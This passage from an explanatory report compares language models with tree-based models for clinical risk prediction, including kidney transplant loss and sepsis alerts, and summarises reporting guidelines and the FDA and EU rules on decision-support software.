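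An alert also indicates a different risk of death in different groups, even when error rates are equal, because a smaller share of flagged patients die in groups where deaths are rarer.

### What a loss on tables leaves open

A language model that performs worse than tree-based models on structured data may still be useful for clinical notes, which tree-based models cannot use directly. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) turned structured data into text, added the clinical notes and fine-tuned several language models. One task was to predict which of 1,516 kidney transplant patients would lose the transplant within 360 days of a clinic visit. They compared the language models on this task with a boosted-tree model that the hospital was already evaluating in a clinical study.

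| Model | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, structured data | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Language models, structured data | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Language models, notes | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Language models, both | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.47 |

On structured data alone, every language model did slightly worse than the trees. With the notes added, the language models matched or slightly beat the trees. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that their approach outperforms the trees, but a lead of 0.01 in AUROC, reported without a confidence interval, is weak support for that. The trees also didn't use the notes. A fairer comparison would add columns drawn from the notes, such as word counts, to the trees' data.

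The notes helped all five language models, which is the more convincing result. The same happened when the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-III, where language models with both kinds of data had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a neural network built to combine them. All these models learned from labelled patients, so the study does not show that prompting alone would work as well.

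A language model can also help without making the prediction. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER, a trained sepsis model, at two emergency departments in San Diego. A very high COMPOSER score triggered an alert by itself. When the score fell in an uncertain middle range, the language model searched the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation based on those signs determined whether to raise an alert.

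In live use with 754 patients, COMPOSER alone and the combined system each found 70.8% of sepsis cases, but 58% of the combined system's alerts were correct, compared with 25% of COMPOSER's. On earlier patients, a language model that judged sepsis from the notes alone found only 34% of cases. Evaluators would have rejected that language model after a head-to-head test, even though using the same kind of model to read notes helped make the combined system's alerts more accurate. The study did not test whether the better alerts improved patients' outcomes.

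### Where a comparison falls among the guidelines

Four guidelines cover different parts of this process. Three tell researchers what to report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether to trust a study.

| Guideline | Applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model | Describe the patients, predictors, endpoint, sample size, missing data, analysis, performance and fairness, and say whether data and code are available |
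| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies of language models in health care | Also give the model's version, what is known of its training data, the prompts and settings, and the role of human oversight |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Readers and reviewers of prediction studies | Judge the quality of a model's development, the risk of bias in its evaluation, and whether the study fits the intended use |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in which staff use an AI system with real patients | Report how the system fits into the work, how staff use and override it, errors, and harm to patients |

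A comparison on stored records needs to follow TRIPOD+AI for the whole study and TRIPOD-LLM for the language model part. DECIDE-AI applies only once staff see the predictions. Large randomized trials use CONSORT-AI, which Agweyu and colleagues followed.

None of the four was written mainly for comparing two kinds of model, so a paper could report every required item and still compare a carefully designed prompt with trees left at their default settings. Researchers should therefore also publish their record of what each side received. Readers can then apply PROBAST+AI to each side separately, since a study may handle one model well and the other badly.

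### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, software that predicts a patient's risk may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

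1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals' decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's approach. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define this term. Another law firm's summary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, also mentions leniency for "certain prediction software". Such software can still legally be a device, and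 the FDA could change its policy.

Software that uses only separate measurements, such as single laboratory results, generally falls outside the device rules, according to the law firm AGG. This would help both of the invented hospital's models, but they may differ on the fourth condition. A doctor can see exactly how a logistic regression calculated a risk, while a language model's written reasons may not be the real basis for its number.

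Under European Union medical device rules that already apply, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it. The EU's AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk and adds further requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements, which now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS.
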